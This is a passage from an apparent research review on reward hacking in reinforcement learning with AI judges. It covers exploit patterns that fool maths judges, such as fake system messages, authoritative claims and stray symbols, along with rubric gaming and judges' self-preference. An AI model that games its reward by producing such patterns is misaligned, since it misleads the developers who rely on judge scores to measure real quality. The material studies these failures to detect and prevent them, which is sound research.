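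On the full test set of 1,319 problems, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while the share that were correct went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The judge–truth gap grew from about 51 to 74 points. Most of the final gap existed before training, because the judge already accepted 65% of wrong answers. In the seed with the smallest effect, that rate rose to 91%, while the judge still accepted about 96% of correct answers. Youden's index, the difference between those two rates, fell from 0.31 to 0.06, which means the judge ended up accepting wrong answers almost as often as correct ones.

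Because the same model wrote and judged the answers, the rise might have come from changes in the judge. Zhou checked this by freezing the original judge and giving it wrong answers from before and after training, on a subset of 128 problems. Its false-positive rate still rose from 65% to 89%, although the number of wrong answers barely changed. Changes in the model's answers were therefore enough on their own to make the judge less reliable. The wrong answers it accepted were shorter after training, so a preference for longer answers does not explain the result.

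A control experiment replaced the judge's verdict with the answer key and kept the algorithm and data the same. Accuracy rose by 3 points, and the judge–truth gap moved by less than 1 point. In the matching runs with the judge's verdict as the reward, the judge's acceptance rate rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat. DPO therefore did not cause the inflation by itself. But the model improved little in such short runs even with perfect rewards, so the flat accuracy under the judge's reward is weak evidence about how much learning the judge prevented. Results were similar in runs extended to five rounds, where acceptance stayed near 90% and accuracy rose by 2.4 points, less than the variation between seeds.

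Zhou deliberately kept initial accuracy low by turning off the model's reasoning and requiring short, structured answers, so that it would get most of the problems wrong. With reasoning allowed, initial accuracy was 76–88% and the gap was only about 9 to 13 points. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions on which the model started at 89%, the gap was −4 points, meaning that the judge accepted fewer answers than were correct. The gap can be small even when the judge accepts a large share of wrong answers, if the model gives few of them. This happened in one mathematics run with reasoning, based on a single seed, where the judge still accepted 54% of wrong answers after training.

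Large gaps can also appear without suppressed reasoning if the task is hard enough. Zhou had a 1.7-billion-parameter model reason normally about programming problems and write 16 programs for each. Choosing the program that the judge scored highest, instead of one at random, raised the gap from 20 to 59 points, while the share of chosen programs that passed hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%. The experiment didn't train the policy, so it shows that the judge had exploitable errors on this task, but not that a policy would learn to produce more of them.

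The outcome also varied with the random seed. Zhou repeated the self-judging experiment on mathematics with Gemma-3-12B and five seeds. In three runs, the judge's acceptance rate rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86%, while accuracy hardly changed. In the other two, acceptance did not rise, so a developer who ran the experiment once could have reached either conclusion. The effect was weaker when Llama-3.1-8B judged itself, perhaps because it accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers at the start. Judges from other model families accepted many of the Qwen policy's errors, even when they judged as a panel, but a judge that had to commit to its own answer before grading rejected nearly all of them.

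### How much a stronger judge helps

Medical advice and scientific explanations seldom have a single correct answer, so Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used rubrics written for each prompt. The policy's reward was the weighted share of criteria that the training judge marked as met. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO twice on each subject, once with a weak judge and once with a strong one. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, matched the majority verdict of a reference panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge, gpt-oss-120b, which Liu and colleagues had used as their reference judge, matched the panel on 92% of criteria in both subjects.

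The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which come from three different companies. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had credited since the previous checkpoint and calculated how many of them the whole panel rejected:

$$\text{share of new credit rejected} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,R}{\sum w\,N}.$$

Here $w$ is the criterion's weight. $N$ is 1 if the training judge marks the criterion as met at the current checkpoint but not at the previous one, and 0 otherwise. $R$ is 1 if all three panel members say the answer does not meet the criterion, and 0 otherwise.

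| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

This figure can rise even if the judge's false-positive rate stays the same, because real improvements become rarer as a policy's performance levels off. This may explain some of the increase under GPT-4o-mini.

Training against the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, improved the policy at first, but the policy later lost part of the gain. In the medical run, the reward calculated from the panel's verdicts rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the reward from GPT-4o-mini kept rising. The pattern was similar on HealthBench, graded by GPT-4.1, where the policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 at step 450, a loss of about a fifth of the gain. The policy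 trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and still scored 0.316 at step 450.

The problem also occurred with larger policies. With GPT-4o-mini as the medical judge, the share of new credit that the panel rejected started near 39% and rose by about 25 points for policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. However, the larger policies earned higher rewards from the panel. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so they could not measure variation between seeds, which Zhou found with Gemma.

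They also had a language model classify 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. In 36% of cases, the training judge had accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 35%, it had credited something the answer only implied or left out, and in 29% it had accepted a related topic or idea in place of the required one. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong judge, but the proportions were nearly the same for both and changed little during training.

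A panel of frontier models is expensive to run at every checkpoint, so the researchers also tested a warning signal that needs no judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared how likely it was to write those same answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities move closer together as the policy learns to follow the rubric without being shown it. In all four main runs, this measure correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of the reward's peak. The training judge's reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so it gave no useful signal to stop.

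A good judge can be inexpensive. Plesner and colleagues compared two low-cost ways of choosing a judge with the best judge they had tested in each setting. The resulting policies scored 1 to 3 points lower on average, and grading cost about 99% less than with the frontier reference judges. They identified both choices after seeing the results, and with one of them the policy scored 6 points lower on the mixed medical tasks. Their comparison covers only the final policies, so it does not show whether the judges made more mistakes as training went on.

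### When a strong judge applies an incomplete rubric

Even with the strong judge, other qualities of the answers declined. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare medical answers from the original policy with answers from the last checkpoint of the strong-judge run. The models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the original policy on 78.4% when they were not.

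On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's ratings rose by 1.07 points for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its overall rating fell by 1.02, and its answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The researchers suspect that the rubrics partly caused this. About 90% of the rubric weight was for including something, and under 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. A policy could therefore raise its reward by adding relevant facts, warnings and formatting, with little penalty for the mistakes that came with them.

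The evidence for this explanation is a correlation, since the researchers did not train a policy on rebalanced rubrics. A comparison with HealthBench fits the explanation, though. HealthBench's rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to avoiding faults, and the trained policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24 on its prompts. Overall quality on the medical prompts also fell less with the strong judge (0.95 points) than with the weak one (2.26 points), according to GPT-5.4's ratings without a rubric.

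The comparison without a rubric still favored one style of answer, because its instructions told the models to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but some users might prefer the fuller answers.

### How far the three studies agree

In all three studies, the training judge's score rose whether the answers improved, stayed the same or got worse. But the studies do not show that every judge becomes less reliable with training, because the share of the strong judge's new credit that the panel rejected was no larger at the end of the runs than at the start. Results were also mixed when Wang and colleagues added a known bias to an AI judge's score. They gave a bonus for a superficial feature, such as certain words or self-praise, and trained a policy on the total. In six of eight settings,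 the total kept rising while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. The two scores began to diverge between steps 68 and 478, depending on the setting. In the other two settings, the policy did not exploit the bonus during the run.

Such late starts mean that several hundred stable steps don't guarantee a longer run will stay stable. The medical runs of Mahmoud and colleagues ended at about step 475, with gpt-oss-120b still reliable by their measure. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, the policies that fooled the same model improved sharply only after 700 to 1,000 steps. The step counts are not directly comparable, because the two teams used different tasks, learning rates and batch sizes, and only Mahmoud and colleagues used rubrics and a KL penalty.

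Two of the three studies also treated AI judges' verdicts as the truth. Mahmoud and colleagues tested their panel on about 3,200 verdicts by human experts in each subject. The panel members' F1 scores were between 79 and 81 out of 100, and gpt-oss-120b, the strong training judge, scored 80. This test therefore gives little reason to trust the panel over gpt-oss-120b when the two disagree, and some of the credit that the panel rejected may have been deserved. There is more reason to trust the panel over GPT-4o-mini, which scored 76 on medicine and 75 on science. The answers in the test came from older GPT-4 models, so it doesn't show how well the panel judges answers from a policy that has learned to get high scores from a judge.

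Benchmarks scored by AI have the same weakness. One policy that Wang and colleagues trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 23.7 on a strict test of instruction following, while a policy trained without the bonus scored 33.3. But the self-praising policy scored higher on Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares answers, by 10.5 to 8.5. Gold labels avoid this problem where they exist, and *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) uses them to track which errors a policy exploits first.

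The policies in the three studies were also small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and their only reward in the main runs came from an AI judge. None of the studies examined whether adding rewards from answer keys and tests, as Moonshot does for Kimi K2.5, prevents reward hacking on tasks that only a judge can score.

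## Which of a judge's weaknesses does the policy find first?

A judge may have many weaknesses, but a policy often exploits only one or two of them in a training run. Training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy sometimes writes it and the judge sometimes accepts it.

Models differ in how readily they exploit an available weakness. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes attempts to make Qwen 3 models exploit deliberately flawed checkers on about 750 programming problems. During reinforcement learning, the models learned to exploit the flaws very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for flaws. The researchers then fine-tuned several models on examples of some exploits and tested them on others. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35% of the new ones. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited the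 checker in about 25% of cases, and Qwen in fewer than 5%.

### Exposure

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, from November 2026, Lyu, Zhao and Qin combine the two conditions in a single number, which they call exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times F$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers the policy writes per training step, $\hat{p}$ is the share of them that show the pattern, and $F$ is the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern. Exposure is therefore the expected number of rewarded answers with the pattern per step at the start of training.

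One run shows how a policy can exploit another weakness before the one with the highest false-positive rate. The policy wrote 256 answers per step. In about 2.1% of them, it just claimed in an authoritative tone that the answer was correct. The judge accepted 61% of these claims, so 3.3 of them were rewarded per step. In another 0.6% of answers, the policy mentioned a justification without giving one. The judge accepted 90% of these, but they were so rare that only about 1.4 were rewarded per step. The policy exploited the authoritative claims first, from about step 60.

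Each reward makes a pattern slightly more common, so the pattern that collects rewards fastest at the start should usually spread first. In the main runs, a pattern had collected between 234 and 804 rewarded answers before its exploitation became visible. The timing followed a simple curve, with $x$ as the exposure:

$$\text{step of first exploitation} \approx \frac{281}{x^{1.03}}$$

Doubling the exposure roughly halves the time.

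### Testing the predictions

The experiment needed policies that already wrote patterns known to fool maths judges, such as stray symbols, gibberish and fake system messages. Only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, fitted any of 14 such patterns. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing about a quarter of them with examples of the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the training set, and the amounts rotated across three versions of the policy, so a pattern's frequency didn't depend on how readily the judges accepted it.

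They then trained the policies with GRPO for 300 steps on maths problems with integer answers. The judge compared each answer with a reference answer, and its verdict was the only reward. The 36 main runs used seven judges and included three control runs without planted patterns. The researchers checked six of the judges on the policy's ordinary answers and found them 93% to 99% accurate. For each pattern, they measured the share of test answers that showed the pattern and were wrong, but that the judge accepted. They counted the pattern as exploited once that share had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive checks.

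The policy exploited at least one pattern in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the pattern it exploited first was the one with the highest exposure. The first pattern exploited also had the highest false-positive rate in six of these runs and was the most frequent in two. In five, it ranked first on neither measure.

The false-positive rate is still a good predictor of whether the policy will exploit a pattern at all. In the 24 core runs, it ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one 93.7% of the time, compared with 97.4% for exposure. Exposure helps most in ranking the patterns that a judge often accepts. The 12 successes are also not fully independent, because the runs started from only three fine-tuned policies.

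Ten more runs were a stricter test because the researchers recorded their predictions before training. Six of these runs used new policies with only two planted patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. The table shows one run from each of the three pairings.

| Planted patterns | Share of answers | False-positive rate | Exposure | First exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
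| Claims of authority | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | Step 60 |
| Empty justifications | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | Never |
| | | | | |
| Stray symbols | 2.5% | 69% | 4.3 | Step 40 |
| Openings with no reasoning after them | 0.7% | 86% | 1.5 | Step 50 |
| | | | | |
| Empty justifications | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | Step 60 |
| Fake system messages | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | Never |

Exposure predicted the first exploited pattern in all six runs. The false-positive rate alone would have predicted the wrong pattern in the four runs with claims of authority or stray symbols, and frequency alone would have done so in the two with fake system messages. Exploitation began earlier than the curve predicted, at 62% to 73% of the expected step, but always within the recorded range. In every run, the leading pattern had more than twice the exposure of the other, so these runs don't show how well exposure predicts the order when two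 patterns have similar values.

Exposure may also explain an earlier result. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on maths with a small DeepSeek model as the judge, and again with a version of that judge fine-tuned to be more accurate. The fine-tuned judge's rewards diverged from GPT-4o's verdicts after about 450 steps, but the original judge's did not, even though simple tests had often fooled it too.

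Lyu and colleagues trained policies against the same two judges. The fine-tuned judge accepted a stray symbol on 63% of problems, and the original did so on 13%. The policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs on hard problems, and the original in one. That was the only run in which the original judge's highest exposure passed 1.92, the lowest level at which any pattern succeeded in the main runs. The policy may therefore have failed to exploit the original judge in the earlier study because it seldom wrote the answers that judge would wrongly accept.

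### Why difficult prompts favour exploitation

In the main runs, the policy exploited the judge only on hard problems. Lyu and colleagues compared hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts, with easier ones it had solved five to seven times. Exploitation appeared on the hard problems in seven of 12 matched pairs of runs, and on the easier problems in none. The judges were no easier to fool on the hard problems, since early in training they accepted 14.7% of answers with the planted patterns on both sets.

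The likely reason is the size of the advantage under GRPO. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of a group of eight, each accepted answer has an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

The factor of 7/8 appears because the training software uses the sample standard deviation. In the first ten steps, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of answers to hard problems and nearly two-thirds of answers to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems, but only 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones.

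Rejected exploits matter as well, because training makes them less likely. If the judge accepts a pattern a share $F$ of the time, the pattern's average advantage is roughly

$$\frac{F-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}.$$

If the judge accepts 61% of answers that claim authority, those answers get an average advantage of about +1.0 on hard problems, where the judge accepts 20% of all answers, but about −0.06 on easy ones, where it accepts 64%. On easy problems, the policy therefore does slightly better by attempting the question. When Lyu and colleagues multiplied a pattern's average advantage by its frequency, the product ranked exploited patterns above unexploited ones 99.3% of the time, better than exposure alone. The effect would remain without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, because an accepted answer's advantage would then be $1-q$, where $q$ is the share of all answers the judge accepts,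 or about 0.8 on hard problems and 0.36 on easy ones.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, derived the same relationship for programming tasks and tested it with a limited budget for stricter checks. When they checked the groups with the fewest accepted answers first, exploitation fell close to zero within about ten steps. When they checked groups in random order, with the same penalty and budget rule, 36% to 52% of answers still exploited the tests late in training.

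The order of the prompts may matter for the same reason. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found in *SimHack* that training on easy programming problems first led to earlier exploitation than many other orders. They suggest this happens because the hard problems then come together late in training, when few correct answers compete with an exploit. Difficulty can also make a model more likely to try an exploit in the first place. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on puzzle games without training them, and most cheated more often as the games became harder.

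But easy tasks are not always safe from reward hacking. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes training a one-billion-parameter Llama model to write short texts under formatting rules, with a hidden bonus for using an unrelated word. When the model had to satisfy every rule at once, which it almost never managed, the word appeared in half of its answers by step 38. This took 47 steps with a single rule that the model already satisfied, and 77 steps with seven rules that left room for steady improvement.

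The difference probably arises because a text can contain the bonus word and still follow the rules, whereas the maths patterns replace the answer. Once every text follows an easy rule, only the bonus word separates high scores from low ones. On easy maths problems, the patterns compete with correct answers that earn full reward.

### Why another pattern can take over

Exposure describes the policy before training, so it can't predict what happens after the first exploit has spread. In the runs with stray symbols, the judge at first accepted about 21% of answers. It accepted answers with either planted pattern much more often, and stray symbols spread first because they were more frequent. As they filled most groups, the average acceptance rate rose towards their own rate of 69%, which left them with almost no advantage. The judge accepted openings without reasoning 86% of the time, so they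 could still gain. They began to spread 10 steps later in one run and 130 steps later in the other, and had replaced the stray symbols by step 300.

A pattern can take over only if the policy still writes it. In one run, claims of authority spread first and stayed dominant because the policy had stopped writing empty justifications, which had a higher false-positive rate. In all six runs where the policy later exploited another pattern, the judge accepted the later pattern more often than the first. A high false-positive rate therefore better predicts which patterns could take over than which will appear first.

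Blocking a single pattern did not stop exploitation. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a fixed rule that rejected every answer showing a chosen pattern. In two runs, they blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, and the policy still exploited the same pattern as in the original run. In the other two, they blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first. This delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other, and then another pattern spread.

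Exposure predicted the first exploited pattern in three of the four runs, while the false-positive rate did not predict it in any. In the fourth run, the judge accepted 30% of answers with the pattern that exposure predicted, barely more than the 26% it accepted from the starting policy. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes a similar problem in reward models trained on human preferences. Removing the reward for one superficial feature, such as length, can shift training towards other features that often occur with it.

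All these runs used one 1.5-billion-parameter policy, maths problems with integer answers, and patterns the researchers had planted. The control runs showed no exploitation in 300 steps, but larger models may find such patterns unaided, as Huang and colleagues' policy did with single symbols and gibberish that fooled the fine-tuned judge. It is unclear whether exposure would be equally accurate for patterns that arise naturally, or for a judge that scores essays against a rubric.

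### Biases that accompany good answers

A biased feature can also appear in an otherwise good answer, as when a sound reply ends by praising itself. Wang and colleagues studied such cases in the bonus experiments described earlier. Their environment, called CHERRL, which they also used to test an automatic detector, calculates the reward as follows:

$$\text{reward} = \text{clean score} + 0.5\,b$$

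One judge applies the rubric to produce the clean score. A second judge sets $b$ to 1 if it detects the chosen feature and to 0 otherwise. Both judges used Qwen3.5-27B, and the policy was Qwen3-4B. The researchers tested four features (certain words, polite or reassuring closings, self-praise and a fixed layout) on general instructions and on health questions.

They dated the onset of reward hacking to the first step at which both the average bonus and the share of top-scoring answers with the feature had passed set thresholds. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and took the most common result. Then they looked at the first 60 steps, before any hacking, and compared how often the feature appeared in good and poor answers:

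$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{\text{odds of the feature in good answers}}{\text{odds of the feature in poor answers}}$$

Good answers were those with a clean score above 0.5. A ratio below 1 means that the feature was more common in poor answers.

| Task | Feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| General instructions | Fixed layout | 0.86 | 301 |
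| General instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health questions | Polite closings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health questions | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

Within each task, features with higher odds ratios had earlier onsets. Wang and colleagues suggest that rewards for good answers also reinforce any feature those answers contain. Self-praise appeared mostly in poor answers, so the low clean scores of those answers partly cancelled its bonus.

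*Alignment Tampering* (2026) studied four reward models that preferred answers without a particular keyword. The policy tended to use the keyword in its better answers, so the reward models still chose answers with the keyword more often when picking the best of several.

The evidence in CHERRL is strongest for self-praise, which came late on both tasks. The fixed layout on general instructions and the chosen words on health questions had similar odds ratios (0.86 and 0.91), but their onsets were 210 steps apart. When calculated over the first 30 steps instead of 60, the ratios were 1.01 for the layout and 0.78 for the words, which would predict the wrong order of onset.

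The layout's late appearance may have more to do with how hard it was to produce. When Wang and colleagues asked the policy directly for each feature, it produced the layout in 66% of attempts and each of the others in at least 95%. Even after the layout appeared in 20% of answers, it took about 140 more steps to reach 30%.

The onset also came earlier when the bonus was larger. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset from step 133 to step 70 for the chosen words on health questions, but only from step 316 to step 262 for the layout on general instructions.

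The two settings without hacking were polite closings on general instructions and the fixed layout on health questions. Wang and colleagues suspect that the features were too rare in those tasks for the policy to discover in time, and that a longer run might have led to hacking. This fits the idea behind exposure, but they did not test it by making the features more common.

### What neither account predicts

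Exposure and the odds ratio suit different kinds of weakness. A stray symbol replaces the answer, so it never appears alongside a good one, and its success depends on how often the policy writes it and the judge accepts it. In CHERRL, nearly every use of the feature earns the same bonus, so the outcome depends on how often the policy uses the feature and how good the rest of the answer is.

A single measure could cover both cases by multiplying how often a pattern appears by the difference between the average reward of answers that show it and that of all answers. For example, if answers with self-praise had clean scores 0.3 below the average, a bonus of 0.5 would leave them only 0.2 above the average clean score. Neither paper tested this measure on the other's kind of weakness.

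Both methods also need a list of patterns to look for, and the invented refusal rules described earlier might not have been on it. Some failures involve no mistake by the judge. For example, Mahmoud and colleagues used incomplete rubrics, and measuring the false-positive rate on each criterion would miss any fault that no criterion covers.

It also matters whether a pattern works on other prompts. In one set of programming tasks that Deng and colleagues studied, many programs with ordinary bugs passed a few visible tests, while programs that hard-coded the answers to those tests were much rarer. Yet hard-coding came to dominate training. One possible reason is that a policy can reuse hard-coding on almost any problem, whereas an ordinary bug usually helps with only one.

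Chance also affects the timing. Deng and colleagues found that repeated runs with the same settings began to hack at different steps, and that a policy that hacked more at the start could take longer to reach the point where half its answers exploited the tests. Their simulator predicted the typical onset with an error of about 11%, but it needed data from ten completed runs on the same problems.

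Even a listed pattern can be too rare to find by sampling. Lyu and colleagues calculate that a pattern missing from 4,000 sampled answers has an exposure of at most 0.19 in their setup, with 95% confidence. If their timing curve held that far below the exposures they tested, such a pattern could still take over after about 1,550 steps. In Prime Intellect's experiments, a bonus word rose from 0.16% of the model's initial answers to 47.7% by step 100 and was still rising.

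## Do judges favour text that resembles their own?

A model trained on a judge's scores can easily come to write like the judge, and a list of suspicious patterns is likely to omit this resemblance. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own text, or similar text, higher than the text's quality warrants. It is hard to measure because a strong model that usually prefers its own answers to a weaker model's may be right.

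### Separating preference from quality

One way round the problem is to compare how different judges score the same answers. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had four families of open models judge each other's answers to 194 prompts. Each judge compared every pair of families in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgments. No model judged its own answers, so the overlap was always between relatives. For a family $f$, the extra support from its own judge is

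$$\text{lift}_f = P(f,f) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j \ne f} P(j,f),$$

where $P(j,c)$ is the average support that judge $j$ gives to answers from family $c$, counting a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0.

| | Qwen | Yi |
|---|---|---|
| Support from the same-family judge | 0.620 | 0.497 |
| Average support from the other three judges | 0.544 | 0.421 |
| **Lift** | **0.076** | **0.076** |
| Support the same-family judge gives other families | 0.460 | 0.501 |
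| Apparent bias if only that judge is considered | 0.160 | −0.004 |

The Qwen and Yi judges favour models from their own families equally, once the comparison allows for how other judges rated the same answers. Without that adjustment, the Qwen judge seems biased and the Yi judge fair, because the other judges also rated Qwen's answers highly and Yi's poorly. The lift that judges gave their own family was positive for all four families, from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma.

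Gold labels, where they exist, allow a direct calculation that doesn't depend on other judges. Let $a$ be the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is really the better one, $u$ the share of its worse answers that it prefers anyway, and $m$ the share of its better answers that it fails to prefer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, show that

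$$\text{bias} = (1-a)\,u - a\,m.$$

This has the same form as the judge–truth gap. Suppose a judge compares its own answers with a rival's 100 times, and its own are better in 70. It prefers its own answer in 67 of those 70 comparisons, and in 12 of the 30 where its answer is worse. That makes 79 choices of its own answer, 9 more than the 70 that were better, so the bias is 9 points. The unjustified rate $u$ is 12 out of 30, or 40%, which the overall figure partly hides.

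Not every judge favours text from its own model family. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Qwen 72B gave feedback written by Qwen models a win rate 2.8 points lower than the other judges did.

### Recognition or familiarity

A judge might favour its own text because it recognises it. To test this, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, showed Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 pairs of news summaries and asked each model which summary was better and, separately, which one it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. Fine-tuning on 500 articles raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them.

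Panickssery and colleagues also labelled each summary with its author's name and then swapped the labels. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary labelled with their own name. The other set showed no clear difference. The researchers caution that the correlation does not prove that recognition causes the preference.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) proposed a simpler explanation in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They used votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two models. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among eight models, three of which undervalued their own answers.

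Wataoka and colleagues then looked at perplexity, which is lower the more predictable a text is to a model. Four of the six open models they analysed favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. The effect was about the same whether or not the judge had written one of the answers, which suggests that familiarity matters more than authorship. They could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4, which had the largest bias, so the explanation remains untested for that judge.

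Awuni and colleagues' results also suggest that judges favour familiar text. On average, judges assigned about twice as much probability to each token of an answer from a model in their own family as to each token of an unrelated model's answer. Controlling for this difference shrank the statistical effect of belonging to the same family by 61%, though the analysis can't show that familiarity caused the part of the effect that disappeared.

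### How much self-preference is unjustified?

A judge may also prefer its own wrong answer because the gap in knowledge that caused the error keeps it from noticing the error. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined such cases using mathematics, general-knowledge and programming questions that had known answers or tests. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of the same seven models. To separate justified from unjustified preferences, the researchers used pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

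Strong models were mostly justified in preferring their own answers. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer on such a pair from the mathematics set MATH500, that answer was correct about 97% of the time. When its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time, but these cases were rare enough that most of its choices were correct. On general knowledge, it chose its own wrong answer over the right one 73% of the time. Judges wrongly favoured their own answers less often when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict.

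Roytburg and colleagues point out that this measure counts only questions the judge answered incorrectly, and on those the judge may struggle to reject anyone's mistake. They therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and kept the competing answer the same. If the judge in the invented example also preferred 9 of 30 wrong answers (30%) by another model, only 10 of the 40 percentage points would be self-preference.

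They applied this control to four earlier experimental designs, including those of Panickssery et al. and Chen et al. Across 37,448 pairs, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. The table gives the average probability that a judge assigned to its own worse answer, and how much higher this was than the probability for another model's worse answer.

| Judge and task | Preference for own worse answer | Excess over the control |
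|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54% | +20 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 65% | +23 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 33% | −5 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 49% | −18 points |

Earlier studies therefore overstated self-preference, but some large models still show it clearly. The estimate for Qwen2.5-72B on mathematics rests on only 20 questions, but the excess on general knowledge was similar, at 19 points over 50 questions. GPT-4 was less likely to prefer a weaker summary if it had written that summary itself than if another model had, which weakens the earlier result on news summaries. Under the control, reasoning before the verdict did not consistently reduce self-preference, and some Qwen judges favoured themselves more when they reasoned.

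The control may remove too much for some purposes. If the substitute answer is close in style to the judge's own writing, subtracting its score also subtracts any preference for familiar text. Training rewards a wrong answer whether the judge accepts it out of self-preference or ignorance. The cause matters mainly for choosing a remedy, because a replacement judge with the same gap in knowledge would accept the same mistake.

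### What each explanation predicts during training

Most of these experiments compare answers from different models, but every answer in a GRPO group comes from the policy. If a judge recognises all of them as its own and adds the same bonus to each, the reported reward rises, but the bonus cancels out within the group and doesn't change what the policy learns.

A preference for familiar text does not cancel, because some answers in a group are more predictable than others. Suppose the judge's score is the true quality $q(y)$ plus $c \log P_J(y)$, where $P_J(y)$ is the probability that the judge would write answer $y$ itself. Putting this score into the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty gives

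$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\; P_J(y)^{c/\beta}\; e^{q(y)/\beta}.$$

The policy moves towards text that the judge is likely to write, and moves further when the KL penalty $\beta$ is weak. If the judge is a frozen copy of the starting policy, $P_J$ equals $\pi_0$, and the first two factors combine into $\pi_0(y)^{1+c/\beta}$. With $c = \beta$, two equally good answers that start with odds of 3 to 1 end with odds of 9 to 1, so the policy becomes more repetitive without learning anything about quality.

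The errors a judge shares with the policy depend more on content than on style. A judge that is a copy of the policy tends to accept the misconceptions behind the policy's mistakes, so the judge's false-positive rate can be high before training begins.

| Explanation | Judge is a copy of the policy | Policy was distilled from the judge | Policy's style moves towards the judge's |
|---|---|---|---|
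| Recognition | Every answer gets the bonus, so it cancels | A bonus only if the judge recognises the copied style | The bonus matters while only some answers earn it |
| Familiarity | The most usual answers become dominant | Scores start high, with less left to gain | Scores rise without better content |
| Shared errors | The judge accepts many errors from the start | The judge accepts errors that the policy learned from it | Little change unless the errors also converge |

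These are predictions from simple models, and more than one of the explanations can be true at once. For example, a policy distilled from its judge may inherit both the judge's phrasing and its misconceptions.

### Judges and the models trained on their output

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested how judges grade models distilled from their own outputs. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned separate student models on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against one another. The leakage score is the percentage by which the win rate a judge gives its own student exceeds the average of the win rates that it and a second judge give that student. If a judge gives its student a 60% win rate and the second judge gives the same student 40%, the average is 50% and the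 score is 20%. The final figure is the average of the two judges' scores.

With Mistral-7B students, the score was 23.6% for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, 16.4% for the Llama and Gemini pair, and about zero for the GPT-4o and Llama pair. The researchers used the GPT-4o and Gemini pair to test how closely related the judge and the source of the training data had to be for the judge to show bias.

| Relationship or training method | Average leakage score |
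|---|---|
| The judge wrote the training data | 23.6% |
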